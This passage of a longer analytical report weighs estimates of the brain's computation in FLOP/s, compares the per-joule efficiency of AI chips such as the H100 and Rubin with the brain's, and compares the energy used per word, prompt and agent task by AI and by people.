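Carlsmith takes this result seriously but doesn't think it settles much. Beniaguev and colleagues themselves expected that a smaller network might suffice, and they were predicting spikes to the millisecond, a level of precision the brain may not need. He also points out that predicting a system can take more computation than the system could be used to perform. Forecasters use supercomputers to predict hurricanes, for example, but a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a good test, which is to teach a real neuron a task that their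 network can perform, such as recognising handwritten digits. If a single neuron could do that, the case for very high estimates would be much stronger.

There is also an argument that dendrites can't add much computation because they branch like a tree, so signals can merge only a limited number of times on the way to the cell body. A simple model that adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one final function takes 1,010 FLOP, counting 10 for the function. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own function, raises the total to only 1,120. However, this comparison assumes that the program processes every input at every time step. The argument is weakest for Carlsmith's main estimate, which it is meant to support, because there the program processes inputs only when spikes arrive, and calculating hundreds of branch functions every millisecond could raise the total a hundredfold or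 more.

### What could make it too high

Counting small parts can also greatly overstate what a machine does. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100, an Nvidia chip that had about 2 × 10^10 transistors switching up to 10^9 times a second. An investigator who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP for each transistor at each tick, and would get

2 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The chip actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Without knowing how the brain works, no one can tell whether its synapses are like transistors in this respect.

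Some evidence suggests that the brain's computation is at least partly redundant. In recordings from living animals, the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons seems to follow about ten underlying variables. The brain may use many unreliable cells to represent one quantity that a computer could store as a single number. Brains also had to evolve using slow, noisy cells that grow from an embryo and run on little energy. An engineer without those constraints might find ways to do the same tasks with less computation.

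Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower estimates stronger than those for higher ones. That seems fair for the question he asked, because finding one method that uses little computation is enough to lower the requirement, while showing that a task needs a lot of computation means ruling out every such method.

### Programs that do part of the brain's work

The functional method estimates the brain's computation without counting synapses, by measuring the FLOP/s of a program that does the job of one part of the brain and scaling that figure up to the whole brain.

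Scientists can estimate the brain's computation by scaling up from the retina, because they understand its task fairly well and can measure both the light going in and the spikes coming out. Two neural networks that predict those spikes, one based on salamanders and one on primates, imply about 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP/s for each of the million cells that send signals down the human optic nerve, or 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina. The brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

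The salamander figure shows how fragile this is, because the computation per cell depends almost entirely on how many cells are assumed to share the network. The network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict one cell and 2.24 × 10^10 to predict 2,500, since most of the computation goes into processing the image. Hans Moravec's older estimate, based on robot vision, was only 10^9 for the entire retina, but it covered little besides detecting edges and motion.

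For the visual cortex, Carlsmith uses EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person. It needs 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so keeping pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. He then makes two guesses. In his middle case, full human ability at this task would need 100 times as much computation, and the task occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain:

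10^10 × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10^15 FLOP/s

10^10 × 100 ÷ 0.0001 = 10^16 FLOP/s

He calls these guesses "very made-up". The percentage is the less reliable of the two because no separate part of the visual cortex is dedicated to naming objects. In mice, for example, the same neurons respond both to what the animal sees and to how it is moving. He compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and it isn't clear that the question has an answer. He treats the exercise only as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't far too low.

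### What current models add

In 2020 the functional method had to rely on programs with narrow skills, such as labelling pictures, transcribing speech or translating sentences. Language models now write working software from a written description, which is one of Carlsmith's examples of what a brain can do. For such a task, researchers can compare the model's computation directly with the amount that is supposed to be enough for the whole brain, without guessing what fraction of the brain the model replaces.

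A language model performs roughly two FLOP, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter it uses in producing a token. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token. At the pace of conversation, about 200 words a minute with two tokens per word, it produces 6.7 tokens a second:

2 × 10^11 × 6.7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s

If the model writes ten times as much text while reasoning as in its answer, the figure rises to about 10^13. If it is also ten times larger, the figure is about 10^14. All three figures are below 10^15, and the first is below the bottom of the mechanistic range. The sizes are illustrative, and the estimate leaves out the computation needed to read long documents, but only large errors would push the total past 10^15.

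This is better evidence than image classifiers could give, but only for the tasks such models do well. Carlsmith's question covers every task a brain can do, so the most demanding one determines the answer. The calculation for a language model doesn't show how much computation a robot would need for surgery or calligraphy. His budget also has to cover learning, which the brain does all the time, while the calculation above covers only a trained model. A model's failures are weak evidence that more computation is needed, since the model may instead lack data or better training.

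### Energy and communication

The limit method uses the brain's power consumption to set a ceiling on its computation. Ordinary computers erase bits as they calculate, and each erasure requires a minimum energy, called the Landauer limit. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 standard FLOP/s. The ceiling is about 10^21 with 8-bit numbers and about 10^19 with today's multiplier circuit designs.

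This ceiling applies to the computer, not the brain. In theory, a system can do long calculations while erasing very few bits, so a brain could do work that would take an ordinary computer more FLOP/s than the ceiling allows. Several physicists and computer scientists told Carlsmith they thought this very unlikely, and he mostly deferred to them.

The communication method assumes that moving information and processing it have to stay roughly in balance. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain's capacity to move information is comparable or inferior to that of a V100 GPU, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts used a benchmark for searching networks of connections and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The two results differ by a factor of at least 100, and both depend on the brain having the same balance between communication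 and computation as a machine. Carlsmith mentions them mainly to encourage further work.

The four methods are not independent measurements, and Carlsmith's overall probabilities are a personal judgement. He gives more than 50 percent to 10^15 FLOP/s being enough and less than 10 percent to a computer needing over 10^21. Up to half of his probability could lie in the six orders of magnitude between the two. Quoting only the 10^15, or treating the mechanistic range as the margin of error, makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

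### Why published estimates disagree

Most of the earlier authors Carlsmith surveyed used the same formula with different inputs. Merkle (1989) multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses a second and got 10^16 operations per second. He also estimated the number of synaptic events from the energy needed to send a spike a given distance, which gave about 2 × 10^15. His retina-based estimate ranged from 10^12 to 10^14, so his three methods gave figures up to 10,000 times apart.

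Two later estimates show how such gaps arise. Freitas (1996) assumed 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing 10 times a second, which gives 10^14 bits per second. He divided by 64, the number of bits a supercomputer uses to store a number, and got about 10^12 FLOP/s. Bostrom (1998) assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, firing 100 times a second, with 5 bits per signal. This gives about 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second, and he counted each bit as one operation.

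Bostrom's result is 160,000 times larger. A factor of 10 comes from the number of neurons, 5 from the synapses per neuron and 10 from the firing rate. The remaining factor of 320 comes from how each author converted signals into operations, which has nothing to do with biology. Excluding the neuron count, this conversion accounts for more than half of the gap in orders of magnitude.

The estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap (2008) range much more widely, from 10^15 to 10^43, because they cover copies of the brain at different levels of detail. In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, participants favoured a level between spiking neurons, at 10^18, and the cell's metabolism, at 10^25. That is well above Carlsmith's range, but the workshop was about how to emulate a brain, and Carlsmith suspects that the choice of participants affected the result.

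A high figure also appears in more recent work. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, give the brain up to 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. They propose that it stores information in the repeating firing patterns of small, ball-shaped groups of neurons. They estimate the total storage at 7.48 × 10^18 bytes, or about 6 × 10^19 bits, and then suppose that the brain works through all of it every 50 milliseconds. Each operation handles three 64-bit numbers, two going in and one coming out:

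6 × 10^19 ÷ (3 × 64 × 0.05) ≈ 6.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s

The storage figure assumes that the brain can distinguish firing times down to the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, which Ma and Guo describe as the physical limit of time. Their own simulations used steps of ten microseconds, which matches the owl's timing, the finest biological timing that Carlsmith mentions. That is about 10^38 times coarser than the Planck time. The effect on storage is much smaller than that ratio, because information grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable moments. Locating a spike within a 10-millisecond window takes about 137 bits at the Planck time and about 10 bits at ten microseconds.

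Ma and Guo's assumption about wiring makes a larger difference. They get 7.48 × 10^18 bytes by assuming that groups of neurons are nested inside larger groups, over several levels. With simple connections between groups, they get 8.24 × 10^15 bytes, still using the Planck time. The same formula then gives about 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is within the mechanistic range.

They also made a second estimate, which is easier to compare with the others. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes a second, for a result of 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18. Those spike rates are the fastest that a neuron could manage given its recovery time after each spike. Replacing them with Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 gives

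Low: 8.6 × 10^10 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 8.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s

High: 8.6 × 10^10 × 10,000 × 1 = 8.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s

This almost exactly matches his 10^13 to 10^15 at one FLOP per event. The disagreement on this route comes entirely from using a maximum firing rate instead of an average. Lennie's energy figures rule out the maximum, because a brain whose neurons all fired 1,000 times a second would need far more power than the body produces.

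### Is FLOP/s the wrong unit for a brain?

Many people object that any such number is meaningless because brains don't do floating-point arithmetic. Brains have no central clock, their signals are noisy and partly continuous, and they store and process memories in the same places. Even Ma and Guo write that their model of the brain is poorly suited to floating-point operations, and they call for a different measure.

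Carlsmith agrees that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" is a confused idea. It could mean the least computation that would do the same tasks, the least that would do them in a brain-like way, or the amount in a system that engineers could realistically discover through training. These could be very different numbers. But his estimate assumes only that a computer could do the brain's tasks with enough FLOP/s. The unit is sensible for this purpose because it describes the computer, so the brain doesn't have to perform anything resembling a FLOP.

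This reply answers the objection only for Carlsmith's own question. The objection still applies to claims that the brain "performs" a certain number of FLOP/s, and two practical problems remain. Some of the brain's physical processes might be easy for living tissue but take a great deal of digital arithmetic to reproduce, which would raise the requirement. A computer also needs enough memory and fast enough connections, and Carlsmith assumes that it has both. Izhikevich ran into the memory limit in a large brain simulation. He couldn't store all the synaptic strengths, which would have filled 10,000 terabytes, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

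The objection also applies to efficiency figures calculated by dividing the estimate by the brain's 20 watts. An estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s gives 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, which is the efficiency a computer would need to do the brain's tasks on the brain's power if those tasks require 10^15 FLOP/s. If a better program could do them with 10^13 FLOP/s, a chip one-hundredth as efficient would be enough, so the required efficiency depends on the program as well as the brain.

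## How far behind the brain is AI hardware per operation?

Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. If the brain's work takes 10^15 FLOP/s, the chip is 35 times less efficient than a brain, far less than the popular figure of a million. With other brain estimates in Carlsmith's range, the H100 could be anywhere from 3 times more efficient than a brain to 3,500 times less efficient.

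### What the chips are rated at

Nvidia's specification sheet gives the H100 a speed of 1,979 teraflop/s (trillion FLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers and a maximum power of 700 watts. That speed assumes that half of the model's weights are zeros. The chip skips the multiplications by zero, but the rating still counts them. Chip makers call this a sparse rating. The dense rating, for ordinary arithmetic with nothing skipped, is half as high:

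9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s ÷ 700 W ≈ 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule

The same division for other chips gives these results, in trillions of operations per joule:

| Chip | Year | Maximum power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | – | about 0.7 | – | – |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | about 1,000 W | about 2 | – | – |
| Google TPU v7 | 2025 | 1,000 W | 2.3 | 4.6 | – |
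| Amazon Trainium 3 | 2025 | 700 W | 1.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 2026 | 750 W | 1.7 | 6.8 | 13.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 2,300 W | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15 |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 1,700 W | – | – | 24 |

The power figures are less certain than the speeds. Nvidia publishes no wattage with Rubin's speeds. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* cites an unofficial report that the company raised the limit from 1,800 watts to 2,300. At 1,800 watts, Rubin's efficiency would be 28 percent higher. The same article gives only a projection for AMD's power, and the AMD speed comes from Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. Microsoft's *Maia 200* puts the chip's power at no more than 750 watts, while a comparison table in heise's *Microsoft Azure*, which also covers the Google and Amazon chips, estimates 880.

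Rubin matters most for a current comparison because customers are buying it in quantity. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports $20 billion in sales for the platform's first quarter.

### How fast the chips improve

The research group Epoch AI tracks the efficiency of AI hardware. Its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) also gives the trend as a doubling every two years, which is the same rate. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the 40 percent but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies only 29 percent a year. It also says the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, or 32 percent more each year. These figures range from about 30 to 40 percent a year.

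Efficiency growth in Nvidia's latest chips falls well short of that range if the number format stays fixed. From the H100 to Rubin, operations per joule at 16 bits rose by 23 percent in four years, or about 5 percent a year. Growth of 40 percent a year would have nearly quadrupled them. At 8 bits they rose 2.7-fold. The rise is 5.4-fold from the H100 at 8 bits to Rubin at 4 bits, the lowest precision listed for each.

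Most of the recent gain came from using shorter numbers and designing chips around them. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision doubles a chip's speed, but it notes that common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, leaving little or no room for further cuts. A forecaster who extends the 40 percent trend for another decade assumes that engineers will find equally large gains elsewhere.

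### What a rating leaves out

A chip reaches its rated speed only when its arithmetic units never have to wait for data. They often do. To produce one token for one user, a language model's chip has to fetch each weight it needs from memory, and it then uses that weight for one multiplication and one addition. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the chip does one FLOP for every byte it fetches. The H100's memory supplies 3.35 trillion bytes a second, which limits it to

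3.35 × 10^12 FLOP/s ÷ 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 0.3 percent of its rated speed

At full power that would be about 5 billion operations per joule, less than a tenth of what Frontier achieves in 64-bit arithmetic. A chip that is mostly waiting draws less than full power, but halving the wattage would only double the figure. Operators avoid most of this loss by handling many requests together, so that they can use each weight they fetch for several requests.

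Less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips, and cooling takes much of the rest, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Nvidia estimates that as little as 60 percent of the power goes to AI work and that failures and restarts waste 10 percent, according to *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, 2026).

If the chips receive half of a site's power and run at 40 percent of their dense rating, the H100's 1.4 trillion operations per joule at 16 bits falls to about 0.3 trillion, and Rubin's 7.6 trillion at 8 bits falls to 1.5 trillion. The 40 percent is illustrative, since the real figure depends on the model and the software. Anyone who counts the machine's cooling plant should also consider counting the whole human body, which uses about 100 watts.

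Nvidia now also rates whole sites of Rubin chips. A 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 chips and reaches 700 exaflop/s at 8 bits, or 7 trillion operations per joule with cooling included. This looks far better than the estimate above, but it's hard to reconcile with the chip's reported power. At 2,300 watts each, 40,000 chips would take 92 megawatts, leaving 8 for the other processors, the network and the cooling. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes measures that would help, including warm-water cooling without chillers and a system for evening out power surges. Nvidia expects these and other changes to fit up to 40 percent more chips under the same power limit. Even so, the chips probably can't all run at full speed and full power at once.

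Ratings can also understate progress. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, a 2026 paper on the limits of a civilisation's computing, points out that Rubin doesn't always beat its predecessor in operations per joule, because its power rose along with its speed. Yet Nvidia says that a rack of Rubins produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a rack of the previous generation, based on a test that the company chose, using one large model. The paper attributes Rubin's rack-level advantage to faster memory and better links between chips. Epoch AI found a similar gap across the industry, where the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

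### The gap at three brain figures

Dividing Carlsmith's range for brain-equivalent compute by 20 watts gives three targets for a chip:

10^13 FLOP/s ÷ 20 W = 5 × 10^11 operations per joule

10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 20 W = 5 × 10^13 operations per joule

10^17 FLOP/s ÷ 20 W = 5 × 10^15 operations per joule

The next table compares them with the chips' dense ratings and with the supercomputer El Capitan, whose efficiency *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* lists as 5.9 × 10^10.

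| Hardware and number format | If the brain needs 10^13 FLOP/s | If 10^15 | If 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, 64-bit | Brain 8 times ahead | Brain 850 times ahead | Brain 85,000 times ahead |
| H100, 16-bit | Chip 3 times ahead | Brain 35 times ahead | Brain 3,500 times ahead |
| H100, 8-bit | Chip 6 times ahead | Brain 18 times ahead | Brain 1,800 times ahead |
| Rubin, 16-bit | Chip 3 times ahead | Brain 29 times ahead | Brain 2,900 times ahead |
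| Rubin, 8-bit | Chip 15 times ahead | Brain 7 times ahead | Brain 660 times ahead |
| Rubin, 4-bit | Chip 30 times ahead | Brain 3 times ahead | Brain 330 times ahead |

The answer varies by a factor of 10,000 across a row, but only by a factor of about 11 between the H100 at 16 bits and Rubin at 4 bits, a step that took the industry four years.

The 8-bit rows are probably the fairest comparison, since 8 bits is the precision Carlsmith had in mind for a synapse's effect. A 4-bit number has only 16 levels, too few to represent the roughly 26 distinguishable levels that a synapse's 4.7 bits correspond to. ServeTheHome (2026) also noted in its coverage of Google's newest training chip that models can't use 4-bit numbers for everything, so the 4-bit rating applies to only part of the work.

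The same figures show where the popular millionfold gap comes from. It starts with a brain at 10^18 FLOP/s and a supercomputer doing 64-bit arithmetic:

- An exaflop brain on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^16 operations per joule, about 900,000 times Frontier's 5.5 × 10^10.
- Replacing Frontier with Rubin at 8 bits divides the gap by about 140 and leaves 6,600.
- Replacing the exaflop with Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s divides it by another 1,000 and leaves 6.6.

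The choice of brain figure accounts for three of the six orders of magnitude in the original claim, and the choice of chip and number format accounts for about two, leaving less than one. This estimate somewhat favors the chip, because it uses a measured speed for Frontier but a rated speed for Rubin. Replacing Rubin's rating with a sustained 10^12 operations per joule makes the final gap a factor of 50.

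Using the newest AI chip in the comparison does not reduce the brain's lead unless the number format changes too. Nvidia rates Rubin at 33 teraflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, a thousandth of its dense 4-bit speed. At full power that is 1.4 × 10^10 operations per joule, about a quarter of Frontier's efficiency. Updating the popular comparison with Rubin but keeping the 64-bit numbers would increase the brain's calculated lead to a factor of 3.5 million.

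### Two recent comparisons

Two comparisons of the brain with current hardware seem to disagree. Olin-Ammentorp's review *More than MACs* finds that the brain's lead is shrinking and may be gone within a decade. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* finds the brain 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude ahead and adds that ten years of rapid progress have not changed the ranking.

Olin-Ammentorp compared the brain's 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic events per joule with published figures for 170 AI accelerators, at whatever precision each one uses. Most of the accelerators fall below the lower figure, though some that use 4-bit or 8-bit integers approach or exceed it. Chips from 2026 reach further into the brain's range. At 8 bits, Rubin and Maia 200 perform about twice as many operations per joule as the lower figure, and at 4 bits the MI455X reaches two-thirds of the upper figure, if its projected power draw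 is right.

The method is slightly biased towards the chips. Olin-Ammentorp equates a synaptic event with one multiplication, but chip makers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. If a synaptic event counts as both, the brain's figures double.

Sachin Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* starts instead from published estimates of the whole brain's processing, which it puts at 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s. At 20 watts, that is 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 operations per joule. For hardware, it uses a single value of 10^12 operations per joule, chosen to allow for data movement, idle time and cooling. Dividing the brain's figures by this value gives the brain a lead of 50 to 5,000 times, or 1.7 to 3.7 orders of magnitude, so the paper's published range for the lead is slightly too low.

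The B200's 8-bit and 4-bit peak ratings in Sharma's table are also probably about double what they should be, because the chip's listed efficiency rises fivefold between 16 and 8 bits, where a doubling would be normal. This doesn't affect his conclusion, because he calculated the brain's advantage from the sustained figure of 10^12.

Most of the disagreement disappears when the two comparisons use the same inputs:

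| Brain figure | Against a sustained 10^12 operations per joule | Against Rubin's 4-bit rating |
|---|---|---|
| Olin-Ammentorp: 3.5 to 35 trillion per joule | Brain 3.5 to 35 times ahead | From chip 4 times ahead to brain 2 times ahead |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*: 50 to 5,000 trillion per joule | Brain 50 to 5,000 times ahead | Brain 3 to 330 times ahead |

Changing the chip figure moves the result by a factor of 15, and changing the brain figure moves it by a factor of 14 at the low end and 140 at the high end. Sharma and Olin-Ammentorp both use 20 watts for the brain, so their brain figures differ only because of how much computation they think it does. Sharma says counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives his low end of 10^15 FLOP/s. That requires the highest common estimate of the number of synapses, 10^15, and a rate of one spike per second. Olin-Ammentorp's inputs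 give 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14. Sharma reaches his higher figures by adding the processing in dendrites and the slower chemical signals, which Olin-Ammentorp leaves out.

Sharma also writes that a 20-watt cortex "outperforms several hundred to several thousand watts" of AI hardware at pattern recognition. He cites no test to support this, and his own ratio would imply 1,000 to 100,000 watts. Operations per joule also can't show whether a machine needs more energy than a person for a given task.

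### What a synaptic event might be worth

One serious argument that the brain has a large lead is that a synapse does more than multiply. Olin-Ammentorp uses the simple count but describes much of what it omits. A synapse's strength changes over short and long periods. Calcium builds up near it and records how active it has been, which helps determine how it will change next. Chemicals from elsewhere in the brain alter its behaviour, and the dendrites process its signals further. An AI chip that had to reproduce all of this would need many operations for each synaptic event, and more to learn, which a synapse does in place.

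Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per event for these complications. Applied to Olin-Ammentorp's figures, that allowance gives the brain 350 to 3,500 trillion operations per joule, which is 46 to 460 times as many as Rubin achieves at 8 bits. Anyone who thinks dendrites do a great deal of useful computing could defend a larger allowance.

However, the extra operations count only if a machine would need them to do the same job, and nobody has shown that it would. Some may be needed only because the brain is built from cells. Each step in sending a signal across a synapse is random, so a brain may need several synapses to do reliably what a chip does with one multiplication. An event would then be worth less than one operation. Olin-Ammentorp suggests that the randomness may be useful, for instance in sampling among possible answers, but a chip can generate random numbers when a program needs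 them. The range of 1 to 100 seems reasonable, and the lower half looks more likely for an AI that only has to perform tasks.

### Memory beside computation

The brain's advantage in storage is easier to defend. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 4.7 bits each and gets 59 to 590 terabytes. None of the 170 accelerators in the review has more than 288 gigabytes of memory, so a brain holds 200 to 2,000 times as much. Rubin also has 288 gigabytes, and the MI455X has 432.

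Holding 59 to 590 terabytes in Rubin's own memory would take about 205 to 2,050 chips. At 2,300 watts each, they would draw between 470 kilowatts and 4.7 megawatts, or 24,000 to 236,000 times as much as a brain. Even 205 chips could do thousands of times more arithmetic than the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, so nearly all of the chips would be needed only for their memory.

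A machine may not need that much storage, for the same reason that it may not need the brain's operations. Olin-Ammentorp notes that the largest language models have a little over a trillion weights, while the brain has 100 to 1,000 times as many synapses. At 4 bits each, a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes and fit on two Rubins. These models still lack many human skills, some of which may need more storage. But they write software and hold a lot of factual knowledge, so much of what people do evidently doesn't require hundreds of terabytes.

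A machine could also keep rarely used weights in cheaper, slower memory. The average synapse is active only once every 1.4 seconds, so fetching only the active weights would require reading 41 to 410 terabytes a second, the combined memory speed of 2 to 21 Rubins. In practice this would be harder, because current chips fetch long runs of neighbouring data much more efficiently than scattered single values.

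The location of the memory matters as much as its size, since a brain uses the strength of a synapse where it is stored. The fastest memory on a chip sits beside the arithmetic units, but each bit takes six transistors, and the cells have hardly shrunk in recent generations of chips. By Olin-Ammentorp's figures, an H100 has 84 megabytes of it in registers and its main cache, about a thousandth of the 80 gigabytes in the separate memory stacks. The chip therefore has to fetch nearly all of a large model's weights from the stacks each time it uses them. Some companies build chips the size of a silicon wafer to keep more memory close to the arithmetic units, but even these may need external memory for the largest models.

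That is why an H100 serving one person performs only about 5 billion operations per joule. This is 700 to 7,000 times less efficient than Olin-Ammentorp's estimate for the brain, even with each synaptic event counted as a single operation. The gap would be close to this for a robot working alone, while a data centre can spread the energy used to fetch each weight over many users.

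## Does an AI use more energy than a person to do the same work?

On 20 February 2026, at an event in New Delhi, an interviewer asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as one and a half iPhone charges. Altman said it was nowhere near that much. According to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman would like remind you that humans use a lot of energy, too*, he then complained that critics compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, citing 20 years of food and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He thought it fairer to compare a trained model with a person answering the same question, and said that by that measure AI had "probably" already caught up with people.

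Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist at the software company Zoho, replied that he did not want to see technology equated with human beings, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026). He objects to making the comparison at all, and measurements cannot resolve that objection. They can test Altman's factual claims, but his claim about answering questions needs different evidence from his claim about learning.

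### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp tests the first claim directly by comparing joules per word. The brain's 6 joules a word assumes an average pace of speech. A slow talker at 100 words a minute uses 12 joules a word, and a fast one at 300 uses 4. Olin-Ammentorp took a public benchmark of 12 language models running on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips and found that the models used clearly less energy per word than people.

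That result depends on batching, which means serving many requests together so that they share the energy of fetching the model's weights. Olin-Ammentorp's formula for this amounts to

energy per token ≈ m + k ÷ b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy that each step takes however many requests there are, and m is the extra energy for each request. With one request, that user accounts for all of k. With 32, each accounts for a thirty-second of it. Very large batches save little more energy and make everyone wait longer.

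Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, gives the example of a model with 70 billion 4-bit weights, which take up 35 gigabytes. Reading all the weights once from the memory stacks in a data-centre chip takes about 1.1 joules. With one read per token and two tokens per word, serving a single user takes 2.2 joules per word for memory reads alone, over a third of the brain's total energy use per word. Sharing each read among 32 users cuts this to 0.07 joules per word for each user.

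People who run a model on their own computer lose this advantage. Adolf divided the peak power of Apple's newest Mac Studio by its speed on a 27-billion-parameter model and got at most 15 joules a token, or 30 a word. That is five times the 6 joules a word a brain uses while attending to one conversation, and the same as a whole body uses at 100 watts. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 might reduce the figure to between 8 and 10 joules a word, which is still more than a brain uses.

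Joules per word is also a crude measure of work because it ignores the quality of the answer, and a model that pads its answer to twice the length looks just as efficient. The benchmark counts only the energy used by the AI chips. In *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates of AI energy use, Bahi (2026) multiplies such figures by 1.72 to account for the rest of the server and the building.

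### Energy per prompt

Google has published a fuller figure of 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant. According to Bahi, the AI chips account for 0.14 of that, and the rest covers the surrounding server parts, spare machines standing idle, and the building's cooling and power conversion. In joules, 0.24 watt-hours is 864, so the same energy would run

a brain for 864 J ÷ 20 W ≈ 43 seconds

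a whole body for 864 J ÷ 100 W ≈ 9 seconds

A person can say about 144 words in 43 seconds. Bahi defines a short chat answer as 250 to 500 tokens, or 125 to 250 words at two tokens per word. While a person speaks that many words, the brain uses 0.21 to 0.42 watt-hours and the whole body uses 1.0 to 2.1. If the median Gemini answer is about that long, Google's figure falls within the brain's range. The figure Altman gave in June 2025 for an average ChatGPT query, 0.34 watt-hours, is also within that range.

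For an ordinary chat answer, a model uses about as much energy as the brain of someone who already knows what to say, and a third to a ninth as much as that person's whole body. If the person has to stop and think, or look something up, the model uses less energy than the brain too. Altman's claim holds for this kind of use.

Altman's own figure is weak evidence, because OpenAI did not explain its method. It also predates GPT-5, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*. But other estimates agree with it. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2026), in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, put the median query to a large commercial model at 0.31 watt-hours. The five estimates Bahi found for the default ChatGPT or Gemini model, or for a typical large service, all lie between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours.

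The claim became true only recently. Google says the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which would put it at about 8 watt-hours a year earlier. That would power a human brain for 24 minutes or a whole body for nearly five minutes, far longer than a person needs to give a short answer.

### Reasoning and agents

Chat answers are now among the less energy-intensive uses of AI. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. An agent goes further by running commands, reading the results and calling the model again. The next table converts Bahi's central estimates for several tasks into human time.

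| Task | AI energy (watt-hours) | Runs a brain for | Runs a whole body for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| One image | 1.2 | 4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 9 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Short video clip | 124 | 6.2 hours | 1.2 hours |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
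| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 4.5 days | 21.5 hours |

The times in the table are break-even points. A reasoning answer uses less energy than a brain if the person would have needed more than 14 minutes, which is plausible for a hard mathematics problem and unlikely for a simple question. The estimates become much less certain further down. The range for a reasoning answer is 1.1 to 34 watt-hours, and one modelling study supplied nine of the ten estimates behind the central figure.

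The figure for an agent task comes from one person's logs. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), Zeke Hausfather, a climate researcher who works at the payments company Stripe, reports typing 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over eight weeks. The prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. Those counts are exact, but Anthropic doesn't publish its energy use per token, so Hausfather estimated the energy with three published methods. He got 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours, with a best estimate of 170, or 150 watt-hours per prompt. By his figures, that would charge a phone about 12 times. The number Altman dismissed is therefore far too low for a heavy agent prompt, though it is far too high for a chat query.

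About 96 percent of the tokens came from the agent re-reading its own earlier work at every step. The text it wrote made up 0.4 percent. Re-reading a stored token takes much less energy than processing a new one, but nobody outside the companies knows how much less. That uncertainty is the main reason the range is so wide. Under one set of per-token estimates in Bahi's database, re-reading would account for about 60 percent of the energy.

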